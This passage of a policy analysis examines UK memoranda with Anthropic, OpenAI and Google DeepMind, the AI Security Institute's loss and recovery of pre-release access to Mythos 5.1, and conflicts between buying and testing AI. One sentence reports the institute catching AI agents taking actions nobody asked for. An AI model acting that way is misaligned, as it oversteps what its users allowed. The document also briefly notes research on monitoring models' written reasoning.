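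Journalists could use the state's public records law to check whether the officials who negotiate with Anthropic and OpenAI also work on SB 53, and whether the companies bring it up with them. The records law exempts developers' incident reports, but many of the purchasing officials' emails and calendars should be open to requests.

Researchers could also compare how Cal OES treats developers that offer a statewide discount with how it treats those that don't. If it questioned Meta closely about a thin quarterly summary but accepted an equally thin one from Anthropic, that would be a reason for suspicion. Outsiders can't make this comparison now because the summaries are confidential. The Legislature can make it if Cal OES or the attorney general shares the reports, and it could ask an auditor without a Claude or ChatGPT contract to read them.

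## The United Kingdom's agreements with the developers its institute tests

Until July 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promoted AI in public services, prepared AI policy and ran the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In 2025, DSIT signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each agreement covered both government use of the company's products and the company's work with the institute.

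Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in his first week as prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes technology policy as scattered across government, but one department still handles both the promotion and the testing of AI. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute all moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, went to the culture department.

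### The three memoranda

The first and shortest agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February 2025. Its main project is to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. The government agrees to prioritise privacy and public trust, and Anthropic and the institute agree to continue their joint research on what AI systems can do and how to make them safer.

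DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It covers more ground but commits OpenAI to less, since many of its plans are worded as things the two sides "may" do. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, is the most specific.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
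|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools for citizens who use government services online | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; possibly lend engineers to departments |
| The institute | Continue joint research on capabilities and risks | Possibly start a programme for sharing technical information | Give it "priority technical access" to frontier models; share more technical information |
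| Data | Use Anthropic's statistics on how people use its models to study the economy | No specific terms | Follow data protection law; share no personal data without a separate agreement |
| Other plans | Support for start-ups, universities and science | Data centres and other infrastructure | Early use of Google's scientific AI tools by British researchers |
| Length | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

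All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none sets a price. The government hasn't promised to buy anything, and Google could stop giving the institute priority access without breaking a contract. The memoranda also put no specific limits on what a company may learn from records of how officials use its products. Any such limits would have to come from the product contracts.

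The Google memorandum addresses conflicts of interest. It gives Google no advantage in future competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict over a purchase. These terms should reassure Google's rivals, but they don't address the possibility that the government's interests in testing Gemini and in buying it could influence each other.

Suppose a minister has to choose between Gemini and ChatGPT for 50,000 officials while the institute is asking Google for early access to its next model. The minister would know about the request and might reasonably worry that rejecting Gemini would make Google less helpful to the testers, even though nothing in the memorandum connects the two decisions and Google would be unwise to connect them openly.

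### Products and projects

The clearest result of the Anthropic memorandum is a planned assistant for GOV.UK. DSIT selected Anthropic to help build and pilot it, starting with advice on finding work and training. The company says the project builds on the memorandum, and that it had been working with DSIT since February 2025 on bringing AI into government services. Anthropic therefore had time to learn what the department wanted before DSIT selected it. Companies already talking to a customer normally have this advantage, and it isn't evidence that DSIT treated Anthropic's rivals unfairly.

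The assistant doesn't yet make the government dependent on Claude. If a pilot stopped, jobseekers could still read the same information on the website. The government would be more dependent if GOV.UK closed phone lines or removed pages because people were using the assistant instead.

British officials were already using the other two developers' models before those memoranda, so the memoranda can't be the reason they chose them. Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when the government launched it in January 2025, according to *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025). IT Pro's *The UK government is teaming up with Google Cloud* reports that councils were due to get Extract, a tool built on Gemini that processes planning documents. Using three developers for different jobs should keep any one of them from becoming indispensable,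 although a council that relies on Extract can't simply switch to Humphrey.

In July 2025 the UK government announced a separate agreement with Google's cloud business. *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* describes it as a way out of lock-in. More than a quarter of public sector systems run on outdated technology, and some suppliers have raised prices after making it too hard for public bodies to move their data. Google Cloud agreed to help public bodies modernise and to aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030.

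Civil servants trained by Google will probably learn on Google's products, and a council that moves to Google's cloud will depend on a new supplier, though newer systems may well be easier to leave than a server from the 1990s. The government says the arrangement may lead to "future commercial agreements". Similarly, in 2021 Microsoft's consultants helped US agencies install upgrades that many of the agencies later paid for.

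The nearest British counterpart to the American discounts may be the technology credits for a new biosecurity laboratory. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the laboratory, and that it will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits. If the credits pay for the two companies' models, the laboratory could build its methods around Claude and ChatGPT and then have to pay full price when the credits run out. Like GSA's savings figures, the £200 million is probably based on list prices.

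### How the institute lost and regained access

The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model. In May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee called the institute's lack of access to future models a "major concern", according to Research Professional News. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, but by then the public can already use it. Early access gives the developer time to fix what the testers find before release.

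For a while the voluntary arrangement worked well for Anthropic's models. The institute evaluated Claude Mythos in April 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another model, Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed it. The likely reason came out two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim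 was to secure American systems first.

The institute couldn't get around this by buying a subscription, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations. Access therefore matters most for models that developers consider too dangerous to sell widely, which are also those that testers most need to see.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to secure it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In early December the government said the institute was still testing the most capable models before release.

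### Access and purchased products

In this episode, the institute depended on Anthropic's permission for access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was following a request from its own government. Anthropic had a memorandum with the UK and a role in building the GOV.UK assistant, but neither guaranteed the institute access, and cancelling the assistant wouldn't have helped the testers. There is no sign that Anthropic withheld the model to win a sale or to punish the institute for a finding. There is also no comparable evidence that the institute depends on a product the government has bought, which would be a different kind of dependence.

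The US government could also cut off products that British departments use. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 White House officials signalled "zero chance" of exempting Britain from restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. A British department that had built a service on one of those models could have been in the same position as the US health department in February, but it could not have turned to an American court as easily.

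This risk may grow as the government uses AI to defend itself. Narayan said in October that two pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and he set up a task force to protect government systems. This benefit would be hard to give up during a wave of attacks. The government is also putting £500 million into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into AI hardware, but these investments are unlikely to produce a substitute for Mythos soon.

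### Whether the law has changed

In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Under this approach, a medical regulator would check a chatbot that gives diagnoses, but it is less clear who would check whether the underlying model can hack a bank.

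The promise was still unfulfilled in 2026, when Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argued that a Burnham government should keep it. On 3 December, a minister's answer recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) cited the institute's "strong relationships" with developers and the government's hopes for an international agreement. The answer mentioned no new legal power, so the institute apparently still has to ask developers for access.

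A law would help if a developer wanted to sell in Britain but preferred not to have its model tested. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale, much as GSA has made it a condition of selling AI to US agencies. But such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling in Britain. A British law can't make an American company defy its government, and a company that had to choose between the two might stay out of the British market.

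### Criticism in Parliament and the press

Some critics expected the agreements to soften regulation. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that OpenAI might hope to make regulators dependent on its tools so that they would favour it in policy decisions. It also pointed out that the memorandum leaves Britain free to accept an offer from Anthropic. The agreements themselves leave future purchases open, which answers a complaint about unfair purchasing. But a company could still gain influence through such things as regular meetings and goodwill, as California's discounts might also allow.

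According to The Stack, there was also an outcry over how little the government had disclosed about the Google Cloud agreement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had also faced accusations of courting technology companies too closely. He argued that hundreds of public bodies were negotiating alone and that he could get them better terms by negotiating for them all. That is a good argument for central purchasing, and the same one GSA makes for OneGov, but it is a weaker argument for withholding the terms, because the public can't judge the agreement without them.

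In September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the institute's loss of access to Mythos 5.1. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office told the Press Association that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Access to OpenAI's model is useful, but the institute could not learn anything about Anthropic's model from it.

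Committee chairs have raised questions about personal ties and accountability:

- Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked how the government had decided that Matt Clifford could take a senior job at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She wanted to know what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so this concerns officials' outside jobs more than the institute's independence.
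- Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

The government has also brought the promotion and testing of AI closer together. In September it made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which leads the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). This could improve safety, because the people promoting AI will hear about the dangers from someone who knows the test results. The dual role could also make it awkward for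 the institute to publish a finding that undermines the Taskforce's plans. Vaintrob proposes separating the incentives of AI buyers and regulators, which would suggest giving the two jobs to different people.

### Unwelcome findings about partner companies

The institute has still published findings that developers dislike, which suggests that the agreements haven't made it timid. Its April evaluation of Claude Mythos found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The evaluation came more than a year after the Anthropic memorandum.

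But Anthropic may not have minded that finding much. It was promoting Mythos for defensive security work, and a government report that the model is very good at hacking is also evidence to customers that it is powerful. A finding that an AI agent ignores its instructions is a better test, since customers don't want such an agent. The institute has caught agents taking actions nobody had asked for, as Stan reported in October.

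The institute has also criticised how the industry measures danger. In July 2026 it warned that developers and policymakers who rely on tests with small computing budgets risk underestimating what models can do (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A model that fails to break into a network on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Developers have reason to dislike this warning, because it casts doubt on reassuring results and calls for more expensive tests.

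The institute went further in a letter published in November. It said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A company would hardly want to hear this from a partner shortly before releasing a stronger model. But the letter suited Burnham, who was telling MPs that humans must keep control of AI. It is therefore better evidence that the institute is independent of developers than that it is independent of ministers.

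The institute also risks less by warning about the whole industry than about a single company, because no developer then has a special reason to withdraw its cooperation. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models but gave combined results. These are useful for seeing how fast AI is improving, but much less useful to a department that wants to know whether Gemini is safer than Claude.

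Under a separate agreement, the institute and Google DeepMind share data and ideas and publish research together (AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). The first topics are AI's effect on the economy and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Neither topic involves assessing Gemini, so the arrangement seems fairly harmless so far. A joint paper on Gemini's safety would be more troubling, because Google would be helping to write an assessment of its own model.

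### Results that nobody outside can see

Readers can't tell from published reports what the institute has left out. Suppose it tests 20 models in a year and publishes findings on five, four of which embarrass the developer. The institute would look unafraid of developers even if it had withheld six worse results for fear of losing access.

Outsiders can't count the missing reports because the government doesn't consistently disclose which models the institute tests. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the government did disclose the test of GPT-6 Astra in September, when it needed to show that the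 institute still had access.

There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help a terrorist, and a developer may need time to repair a flaw. These reasons justify withholding or delaying the details, but seldom justify hiding that a test took place.

The institute could give a parliamentary committee a confidential list of every model it has tested, with its main conclusion about each one and, where it did not publish, the reason. MPs could then check whether the unpublished results were worse for companies that control access to important unreleased models.

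Researchers could make a rougher check without secret documents by comparing the institute's reports on different models. The institute needs no special permission to test a model that anyone can download, so concerns about access should not affect its reports on such models. If it described a flaw bluntly in a downloadable model but the same flaw much more mildly in an unreleased one from Anthropic or OpenAI, its need for access would be a plausible explanation.
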